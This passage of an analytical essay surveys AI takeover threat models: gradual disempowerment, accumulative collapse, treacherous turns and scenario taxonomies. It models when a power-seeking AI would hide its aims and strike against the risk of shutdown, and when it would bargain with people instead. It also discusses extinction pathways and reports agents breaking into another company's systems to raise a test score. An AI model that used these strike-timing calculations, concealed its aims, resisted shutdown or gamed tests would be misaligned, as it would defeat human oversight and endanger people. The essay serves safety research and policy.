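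That story depends on the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error can teach an AI to reduce reported crimes, but teaching one to prevent crime is much harder. Christiano expects law enforcement to suppress complaints and hide its own failures, while companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. He also expects investors to grow richer on paper while losing influence over the world, because their advisers mislead them about how their money is used.

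People correct these problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct without AI, and relying on AI brings back the gap between what they can measure and what they want. Most people are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when everyone recognises that people have lost control.

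*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route to a similar outcome. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without people. AI could remove that dependence even if its abilities improved steadily and there was no "coordinated power-seeking".

Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic argument with wages. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Because people spend their wages on what they want, companies have reason to supply it. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff and human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI for the cost of computing power, whereas a person needs years of training.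 Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. People who expect a profession to disappear have less reason to train for it, which makes its replacement more likely.

Human influence can shrink while living standards rise. Suppose an economy grows by 8 per cent a year, and the share of spending that people control falls by a twentieth each year. After 50 years, people spend about 3.6 times as much as at the start, but their share of spending is only about 8 per cent of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

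Culture has also depended on people to make it and pass it on. If machines write the stories, produce the art and provide much of the companionship, ideas may spread without benefiting the people who hold them. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. AI may also give that government new ways to influence what people believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

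The three processes reinforce one another, so their effects compound. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI will spend part of that profit on changing policy and public opinion. The steps are therefore not fully independent, but no particular step is necessary, since a country could keep all its human judges and still lose control of its economy.

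### A strategy needs a strategist

Gradual disempowerment is a cumulative process, in which many small changes add up to a defeat, but it may not be a strategy. A strategy requires someone who chooses the actions because of what they will add up to. American submarines sank freighters because the US Navy wanted Japan to run out of them. A company that replaces its accountants with software wants to cut its costs, and it would do the same if this had no effect on humanity's position.

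Suppose the small shops in a town close one by one over 15 years. A retail chain may have planned this, opening next to each shop in turn and selling at a loss until that shop closed. Or thousands of residents may have started shopping online, each to save a few pounds. Either could produce the same list of closures. If a chain was responsible, the town could take it to court or bargain with it. The residents have no leader to bargain with, and many of them are sorry the shops have gone.

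Processes full of people and machines with their own plans fall between these extremes. In Part I of Christiano's essay, reformers meet resistance from millions of AI systems, each pursuing its own simple target. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies lobby governments. From outside, this can look like a strategist defending its gains. One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when people block a route. A strategist will look for another way to the same goal, even one that takes more resources, while a process continues by another route only where someone still benefits, as when a ban on automated factories in one country moves the work to another.

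Drift and threshold apply to a process as well as to a strategy, because human influence can shrink faster than people restore it and can fall to a level from which they can't recover. Exposure does not apply to such a process, because there is no hostile effort to discover, and the company replacing its accountants may announce it publicly.

An AI planning a takeover could also hide inside such a process. For the first 20 years, the patient AI that Yampolskiy describes would leave almost the same record that Kulveit and colleagues expect without any hostile AI. In both cases, hospitals, banks and ministries would buy useful systems, and each purchase would make sense. Observers could not tell from the purchases alone whether they were part of a takeover plan.

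### Collapses that nobody aims for

A gradual process can still end suddenly. In Part II of Christiano's essay, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems perform well in training because that is a reliable way to gain influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless, so people give them more to do.

In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then, during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few of these systems stop behaving as intended. This makes the disturbance worse, and more systems do the same. Christiano thinks people would probably be unable to get rid of the influence-seeking systems afterwards.

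The systems don't need a common plan, because each has its own reason to stop cooperating once it cares more about its position after the catastrophe than about the approval of existing institutions. Their behaviour amounts to accumulation followed by something like a strike, but an outside shock determines when it happens. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The leaders may have lost control long before then, without any distinct event.

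*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, draws the most explicit contrast between sudden and gradual catastrophe. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. According to what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent AI. She takes this to be the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together.

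Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions, none of them catastrophic alone, gradually weaken society's ability to recover "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Although the damage builds up slowly, she expects the collapse itself to be quick.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER after its risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-made fakes have spoiled public debate. Criminals break in through household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

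In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Unstable markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that civilisation might not recover.

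Kasirzadeh finds three differences between the hypotheses. In the decisive one, the trouble starts with a single superintelligent AI that can reach almost every part of society, and the damage accelerates in one direction with nothing to check it. In the accumulative one, it starts with many ordinary AI systems and spreads through particular sectors, while society gradually becomes less able to correct itself. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. To catch an accumulative one, she wants regulators in many sectors to share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

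The cyberattack in her scenario resembles a final stroke. But unlike Giap at Dien Bien Phu, whoever attacks the power grids need not have caused the earlier damage or want civilisation to collapse. The attack leads to collapse because the earlier damage has already weakened civilisation.

Kasirzadeh's terms divide the scenarios differently than a classification by strategy would. *AI 2027* involves years of accumulation, but its race ending counts as decisive because a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone within hours. Even her example of a decisive catastrophe, a paperclip-maximising AI, first gathers computing power and uses it to gather more. Gradual disempowerment fits neither of her hypotheses exactly, since it needs no superintelligent attacker and no triggering event. Her accumulative path ends with a ruined civilisation that nobody controls, which would be an existential catastrophe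 but not an AI takeover.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Does anyone plan the outcome? | Do the steps depend on one another? | Is there a final stroke? | What has to go right in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (Bostrom) | Usually the AI | Yes | Yes | Nobody discovers the AI's aims while it is weak |
| Sable (Yudkowsky and Soares) | The AI | Strongly at first | Yes, followed by more growth | The AI escapes unnoticed, and people respond to the virus by relying on AI |
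| AI 2027, race ending | The AI | Strongly at first, weakly later | Yes | The successor is loyal to the AI, and the committee votes to continue |
| Patient AI (Yampolskiy) | The AI | Weakly | Probably | The AI keeps its aims and its secret for decades |
| AI-enabled coups (Forethought) | People | Strongly, where loyalty passes between generations of AI | Yes, except in backsliding | Disloyal systems pass their tests and reach the military |
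| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Nobody | Weakly, though effects reinforce one another | No | Nothing in particular, if the incentives last |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nobody | Weakly, though effects reinforce one another | No | Nothing in particular, if AI outcompetes people at most work |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Separate AIs, with no common plan needed | Weakly until the shock | A sudden breakdown, except in the bloodless version | Influence-seeking systems survive training and spread |
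| Accumulative hypothesis (Kasirzadeh) | Nobody | Weakly until the trigger, then strongly | A trigger that nobody need have planned | A shock arrives when society is too weak to recover |

The entries for Bostrom's and Yampolskiy's AIs depend on how one reads their scenarios. Hardly any of the scenarios consists of a single stroke alone. In most of those with a final blow, the AI or the plotter first does a great deal to make that blow likely to succeed.

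A taxonomy published on the Alignment Forum in 2021 sorted seven takeover scenarios by other features, namely whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many, and what goals the AIs pursue. Christiano wrote three of the seven. In the one not yet described, AI systems learn to make the world look good to their human supervisors and eventually seize the cameras and other sensors the supervisors rely on. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote two about automated economies that use up the water and oxygen people need. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, one AI among many buys more hardware, improves itself faster than its rivals and becomes able to defeat them all.

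| Scenario in the 2021 taxonomy | Do AI abilities jump suddenly? | How many AIs take over? | Kind of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI becomes superintelligent ("brain in a box") | Yes | One | Single stroke |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes | Several | Fast accumulation, then open control |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | Many | Accumulation without a stroke |
| Seizing the sensors (Christiano) | No | Many | Accumulation, then a stroke |
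| Production web (Critch) | No | Many | Accumulation without a clear stroke |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No | Many | Accumulation, then usually a breakdown |
| Pulling ahead of rivals (Kokotajlo) | No | One | Accumulation, then a stroke |

The last column is not part of the taxonomy and can't be predicted from the other columns alone. Both slow AI progress and a world with many AIs can lead to a violent seizure of power or to no seizure. All seven scenarios count as takeovers because the taxonomy defines a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals ending up making the most important decisions, whether or not they seized the power to do so.

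Researchers were divided over these possibilities when the taxonomy appeared. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers, asking them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each possible cause. On average, they gave about 16 per cent to a single superintelligent AI, 18 per cent to the scenario in Part I of Christiano's essay, 16 per cent to the one in Part II, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and the rest to other causes. They answered before ChatGPT, *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* appeared, so researchers today might well give different numbers.

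## When a power-seeking AI would wait and when it would strike

In many takeover scenarios, the AI waits until it is almost sure to win. But its developers may shut it down or replace it while it waits. An AI that wanted power would therefore have to weigh the better odds it might have later against the chance that it would no longer be running by then.

### What takeover requires of an AI

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out the conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Some concern how the AI makes decisions. It must be able to form plans and choose among them, and those plans must drive its behavior. It must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include taking over.

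The AI must also have goals that concern, at least in part, outcomes in the world over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. An AI that has to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a month-long takeover.

An AI can meet all these conditions and still have no good reason to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith compares the AI's favourite takeover plan with its best benign alternative, meaning its best plan that doesn't involve taking over. Which it prefers depends on how much it values that alternative, how much it would value the world after a takeover (its ambition), and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over (its inhibitions). It also depends on the chance of success and how bad failure would be.

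Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to go on the run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values her present life at 50, life on the run with the money at 90, and getting caught at 0. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 20, to 70, the theft is worth 0.5 × 70, or 35. That is less than 50, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 71 per cent.

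### When success is easy

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much of Yudkowsky's writing assume that an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is almost certain, the AI need not worry about failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. An AI trained not to lie, for example, might find a plan that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. Such an AI has reason to take over if it values the resulting world even slightly more than its best benign alternative. Similarly, if the employee were certain to get the money without lying or stealing, that would be worth 90 to her, compared with 50 for her job.

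In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it does, a takeover could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 of a percentage point. Carlsmith points out that the plan looks much less appealing if it carries even a 1 per cent chance that people shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip.

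Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses formal decision theory to reach a related conclusion. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the idea is often little help in predicting what an agent will do. Whether an AI would gain more useful power by controlling a shipping company or a laboratory depends on what it wants. Near-absolute power would be useful for almost any goal, because its holder could bring about almost any outcome. The idea is therefore more helpful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than that of a weaker AI.

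Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people are safe from an AI that would find takeover difficult. He thinks humanity is on course to depend partly on powerful AIs choosing not to seize power. He also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, after very rapid progress, the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage. But by then people could use other AIs, only somewhat weaker, to guard against it.

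RobertM, who commented on Carlsmith's 2024 post, is more pessimistic. He expects a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) to place almost no value on the benign alternatives people could offer. If people tried to make good behaviour its best option, he thinks it would choose plans that looked benign while improving its position.

### Confronting people now or never

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Denis Saklakov, 2026) reduces the decision to a formula. The AI earns a reward *r* in every time step that it runs. It multiplies the value of future rewards by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so if γ is 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99 per cent as much as the same reward now. While people control the AI, they shut it down with probability *p* in each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can remove this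 risk by confronting them. It loses *C* and one step's reward by doing so, but then earns *r* in every later step.

Cooperating for as long as people allow is worth *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and confronting them immediately is worth γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*. If the reward per step *r* is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown per step *p* is 1 per cent, cooperation is worth about 50 and confrontation 99 − *C*. The AI should therefore confront people if *C*, the reward lost by confronting them, is less than about 49. If γ is 0.9 and *p* is 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, confrontation is never worthwhile, because the AI gives too little weight to the future reward it would protect.

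Saklakov finds that the AI should confront people at once or never. If *C* is 10, confronting people now is worth 89 in the first example. If the AI waits one step, it earns 1 and has a 99 per cent chance of still being able to confront them, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 89, or about 88.2. The next step presents the same choice, so if waiting once is a mistake, it always is. If *C* were 60, confrontation would be worth only 39, less than cooperation, and waiting would not change that.

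This result assumes that the rewards, risks and costs stay the same over time and that confrontation always succeeds. Saklakov states both assumptions and notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve the AI's odds or lower its costs.

Assuming certain success makes confrontation look much better. If the AI instead succeeds with probability *q* and gets nothing when it fails, confrontation in the first example is worth 99*q* − *C*. Even if *C* were zero, the AI would prefer to cooperate unless *q* were above about 51 per cent.

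Saklakov also argues that people can't have a stable peace with an AI that would lose nothing by confronting them, because they would expect a confrontation and try to shut it down first. But his model treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, although people choose it. In the first example, if that chance were below about 1 in 10,000 per step, the AI would cooperate even if it lost nothing by confronting people. A believable promise not to shut this AI down would therefore remove its reason to fight, since it would gain only safety by winning. The same promise would leave people exposed to an AI that also wanted more resources.

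His further claim that nearly all goals would lead an unaligned AI to confront people relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including Turner's. The formulas above don't depend on the theorem, but they describe only an AI whose goal is a steady reward that it can earn only while it keeps running.

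### An illustration in which waiting improves the odds

The model in this section relaxes both of Saklakov's assumptions. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. The AI's chance of success if it strikes in period *t* is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8^*t*. This chance starts at 40 per cent, rises to 50 per cent after one period and 74 per cent after five, and levels off towards 90 per cent. The AI values a successful takeover at 1, and failure, shutdown or replacement at 0.

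If the chance of shutdown or replacement is *h* per period, the AI is still running in period *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its chance of taking over by striking in period *t* is this probability multiplied by the strike's chance of success.

| Chance of shutdown or replacement per period | Best period to strike | Chance of success in that period | Overall chance, including the risk of waiting |
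|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 86% | 77% |
| 5% | 5 | 74% | 57% |
| 10% | 2 | 58% | 47% |
| 25% | 0 (at once) | 40% | 40% |

The AI should wait as long as the improvement in its chance of success by the next period outweighs the risk of being shut down before then. Waiting one period at the start raises its chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, but a 20 per cent risk of shutdown would cancel this gain, because 0.8 × 50 is 40. Later improvements are smaller, so even a small risk eventually makes further delay a mistake. At a risk of 5 per cent, waiting until period 10 would lower the overall chance from 57 to 51 per cent.

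How bad an AI considers failure can matter as much as the risk of waiting. Suppose it values a failed attack at −0.5, perhaps because people would respond by deleting other AIs that shared its goals. The best time to strike then moves from period 5 to period 7 if the risk of waiting is 5 per cent, and from period 0 to period 2 if it is 25 per cent. If the AI facing a 25 per cent risk could instead expect cooperation to be worth 0.5 overall, it would not attack.

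A rival AI can have the same effect on timing as a developer who replaces models often. If an AI faces a 5 per cent chance of shutdown in each period and a separate 20 per cent chance that a rival takes over first, the combined risk is 24 per cent. The AI should then strike immediately, even though its developers are no more likely to replace it than before.

### What frequent replacement does

In the illustration, raising the risk of replacement from 5 to 25 per cent per period lowers the AI's chance of taking over from 57 to 40 per cent and raises the chance of a failed attack from about 20 to 60 per cent. A failed attack could do great harm, but it would give people much clearer evidence of the AI's aims than years of good behaviour would.

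The benefit depends on what people do with this evidence. If they respond to a failed attack by deploying a similar AI, the new one will face the same choice. If three such AIs each attack with an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. Frequent replacement is much safer if new AIs start with little power. If each attack had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds would be about 14 per cent.

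A very weak AI might not strike early, however. Suppose its chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises to 22 per cent a period later. Even with a 25 per cent chance of being replaced before then, waiting gives it about a 17 per cent chance of success, more than three times its chance if it struck at once. Frequent replacement gives an AI reason to strike early only when its odds are already fairly good compared with those it could reach by waiting. An AI might also strike early if it had no prospect of better odds, as with bold play at roulette.

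Replacement also matters less to an AI that expects its successor to share its goals. Suppose half of all replacements preserve those goals and let the successor continue from the same position. A 25 per cent replacement rate then carries only a 12.5 per cent risk of replacement by an AI with different goals, and the best time to strike moves from the start to period 2. Developers who wanted frequent replacement to limit an AI's patience would therefore need the replacements to have different goals. An AI with a long tenure has the most reason to be patient, like Yampolskiy's AI that waits for decades.

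### Settling instead of fighting

A settlement that the AI valued at 0.6 at the start would be better for it than either a 57 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of takeover. But the AI with a 1 per cent risk of replacement would do better to wait, because waiting gives it a 77 per cent chance of success. An AI that expects to keep running for a long time can therefore hold out for better terms. People might not have to give up 60 per cent of everything they value to provide such a settlement, because the AI might want something that matters much less to them.

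The comparison assumes that the settlement is binding. If the AI gets nothing when people break their word, it must be about 95 per cent sure they will keep it to prefer a settlement worth 0.6 to the 57 per cent chance of success. If its alternative is to strike at once with a 40 per cent chance, it needs to be only about 67 per cent sure. People also have reason to doubt the AI's promise, because by period 3 an attack would succeed 64 per cent of the time, which is better for the AI than the settlement.

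*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model, a standard theory of war, to this problem. In the model, two sides compete over a pot of resources, and fighting destroys some of it. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40 per cent of the original amount (0.5 × 0.8) from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

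Disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal. If both sides think they have a 70 per cent chance, each expects to get 56 per cent of the pot by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to an AI's chances in a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Both sides might bluff, and some people might not accept that an AI could be an opponent.

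Secrecy would make a bargain even harder, because an AI that is hiding its aims can't ask for a settlement without revealing that it might otherwise fight. If people responded to half of such requests by shutting the AI down, asking for a settlement worth 0.6 would have an expected value of only 0.3. The AI might do better to stay silent, even if both sides would have preferred a deal.

A shift in power can also cause war when both sides know the odds. In the illustration, the AI's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent at the start and 74 per cent in period 5. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, as before, people can expect 48 per cent of it by fighting at the start. By period 5, the AI would reject any bargain that gave it less than about 59 per cent, which leaves people at most 41 per cent. If people can't hold the AI to an earlier bargain, they do better by attacking at once. The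 AI may foresee this and attack first, even though it would otherwise prefer to wait.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival became stronger. He thinks sudden improvements in AI would be especially dangerous, because two sides can adjust a bargain more easily when power changes gradually. Some concessions would themselves shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it somewhat stronger in the next negotiation, and an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker.

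He also doubts that a conflict would stay limited. Human enemies have sometimes respected a border or spared each other's cities, partly because each side could recognise the limit and expect the other to observe it. An AI may have no territory or cities for its enemy to spare, so an early attack by a weak AI might lead to a much larger conflict than we would expect from its strength alone.

Advanced AI could make some promises easier to trust. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists several ways machine intelligence might alter bargaining, including by changing the ability to make credible commitments. For example, people might one day be able to check an AI's code for a commitment to keep a bargain. They can't do this reliably with today's systems, because their reasoning is difficult to interpret.

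The bargaining model applies best when neither side is much stronger than the other. Goldstein excludes systems so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and compares them to a person stepping on an anthill. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might not need to bargain.

### Many small deals

A single treaty in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be very hard to enforce, because if one side broke it, the other might not survive to sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. An AI could then, for instance, trade its work for computing power in deals small enough for a court to enforce.

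Salib and Goldstein argue that, without such rights, people and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if both stayed peaceful, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Companies will want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of their goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The first AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Threatening further punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down.

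Repeated trade could make peace more valuable than a successful attack. Suppose a takeover is worth 1 to the AI and each period of trade is worth 0.05. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced each period, trade has an expected total value of 1, so the AI has no reason to attack even with a 90 per cent chance of success. If the chance of replacement is 25 per cent, the expected value of trade falls to 0.2, half of the 0.4 the AI could expect from striking at once. In this example, frequent replacement reduces an AI's reason to cooperate as well as its reason to wait.

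For this to work, people must keep having something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last longer than many expect, because even if AIs become better at every task, they may still gain by leaving some work to people. Their argument is weaker if an AI could easily take the same resources by force, or if the land and energy that support people became worth more to AIs than human work.

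The AI researcher Matthew Barnett similarly argued in the comments on Carlsmith's 2024 post that an AI could get rich lawfully by selling its labour. He said this might serve its goals better than a war that people and other AIs would resist. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that lawful or peaceful routes can also end in disaster. He imagined AIs that get their pollution legalised and build factories on the seabed until the oceans boil. Trade may therefore remove an AI's reason to strike without stopping it from gradually gaining control.

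### AIs that do not calculate

All these models assume that the AI compares its options and picks the one with the highest expected value. Some researchers think that competition or training will push any sufficiently capable AI towards behaving this way, because other ways of deciding lead to avoidable losses. Tarsney uses the assumption but is sceptical of this argument for it. Carlsmith distinguishes between being able to plan and acting on a plan. A language model may be able to write a good takeover plan even if no such plan guides what it does.

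The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to explain as a well-timed bid for power, since OpenAI's agents seem to have been mainly interested in their score on a test. An agent like this may break into another company's computers without considering whether its odds would be better next year. Replacing it more or less often would not affect its timing in the way the models predict.

An AI that does calculate its odds may also get them wrong. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of taking over and should all wait, but five wrongly believe their chance is 70 per cent. If only those five strike, each attempt will have a 90 per cent chance of failing, and any failures will reveal little about the 95 still waiting.

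Some AIs might move towards takeover without ever choosing a moment to strike. Carlsmith notes that an AI may at first want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival. He expects AIs in takeover scenarios to aim directly at takeover at some point, but by then earlier gains may already have improved their odds. An AI that asks for more computing power to finish each task could gain this advantage without having planned to use it.

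## How the kind of strategy changes the plausibility of AI takeover

A sudden attack can fail if somebody discovers the plan. A takeover that nobody planned avoids that risk, but it needs decades of favourable trends. Because the scenarios rest on different premises, evidence against one may not affect another, or may even make it more likely.

| Kind of scenario | What it needs most | What it can largely do without |
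|---|---|---|
| Sudden stroke | A large lead in capability, secrecy until the attack, and the right particulars on the day | Years of public trust and dependence on AI |
| Build-up, then a stroke | Secrecy and unchanged aims throughout the build-up | An overwhelming lead at the start |
| Gradual process with no strategist | Human influence that keeps shrinking despite society's corrections | Secrecy, shared aims among AIs, a final attack |
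| Collapse of a weakened society | Damage that outpaces repair, and a large enough shock | A plan, or one dominant AI |

Experts who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about premises like these, not about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82 per cent contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but their arguments cover much of the public debate.

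One pair is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who is optimistic about AI. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects any breakthrough to spread through the industry too quickly for one actor to gain a lasting decisive advantage. If he is right, a sudden stroke is much less likely, but a gradual process could continue because it works just as well when every company has the technology.

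Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. In his argument, the defenders, rather than the AI, need a long series of successes. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that people can't recover from the failure, which LeCun disputes.

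### Whether an AI could build the means of attack

Building a new weapon takes more than a clever design. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Critics of sudden takeover scenarios argue from such cases that an AI would also need precise factories, unusual materials, experimental data and practical skills that people learn only by doing the work. A new pathogen would need tests on living things, since its designer would want it to work the first time.

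Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If a weapon takes four years to design and six to build and test, an AI that designs a thousand times faster still needs slightly more than six years. It could shorten the remaining time by running tests in parallel, but that would require more laboratories, and more people might notice.

The comparison with fighter aircraft probably overstates the delay. A government wants an aircraft that pilots can fly safely for decades, whereas an attacker may need something that works only once. An AI might also avoid building anything new by breaking into existing weapons or using commercial laboratories. If it had five independent routes with a 30 per cent chance each, at least one would work 83 per cent of the time. But all the routes might depend on the AI keeping its computers running once people realised what was happening.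 If it had only an even chance of doing so, its overall chance of success would fall to 42 per cent.

These delays most reduce the chances of an AI that starts with little more than computer access and tries to strike within weeks. They matter much less in *AI 2027*, where people spend years building robots and factories for the AI because they want what it produces. The objection therefore makes a takeover after a long build-up look more likely relative to a quick one.

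The same is true of doubts about persuasion. Napoleon commanded armies partly through personal presence, which an AI working through text or video might lack. If it hired people instead, a government could freeze its accounts. If it worked through a human front man, it would depend on him. But an AI doesn't need devoted followers if enough people have their own reasons to protect it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, suppliers and investors whose livelihoods depend on AI. Such a bloc would take years to form, so an AI attempting a quick takeover couldn't count on it.

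### What it would take to kill everyone

Several of the best-known scenarios end in human extinction, which is harder to bring about than a collapse of government. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, described his team's 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The team assessed whether an AI could cause extinction but did not consider whether it would try.

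Nuclear weapons came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all the warheads in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to follow this single stroke with a long campaign to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves.

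Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

This is a cumulative strategy, because closing one factory would not remove the gas that the others had released. Its weakness is the risk of detection over a long period. An AI with 100 secret factories, each making 100,000 tonnes a year, would need 30 years to make 300 million tonnes, and during that time inspectors could find the factories or measure the gas in the air.

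Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met all four of their conditions. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

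As with the steps of a coup, multiplying separate probability guesses for the four conditions would underestimate the chance that all four hold if they tend to occur together. For example, an AI that could secretly control chemical plants would probably also be good at persuasion.

Takeover doesn't require all of this. An AI could hold lasting power over a world with millions of survivors, or over one in which nobody had died. The difficulty of reaching the last isolated island is therefore not a strong reason to doubt takeover. A much better reason is that the AI would have to keep running without people. An AI that killed the engineers who ran its power stations would defeat itself unless it already had machines to replace them. A long period of automation would also do more to meet this condition than the other three.

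### Planning in a world that nobody can predict

Even an AI with enough factories would have to act in a world it couldn't fully predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Since no instrument is perfectly precise, intelligence alone can't remove this limit on prediction.

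Better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend that to about 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise to about 30.

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligent AI, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic or how much chaos affects what people do.

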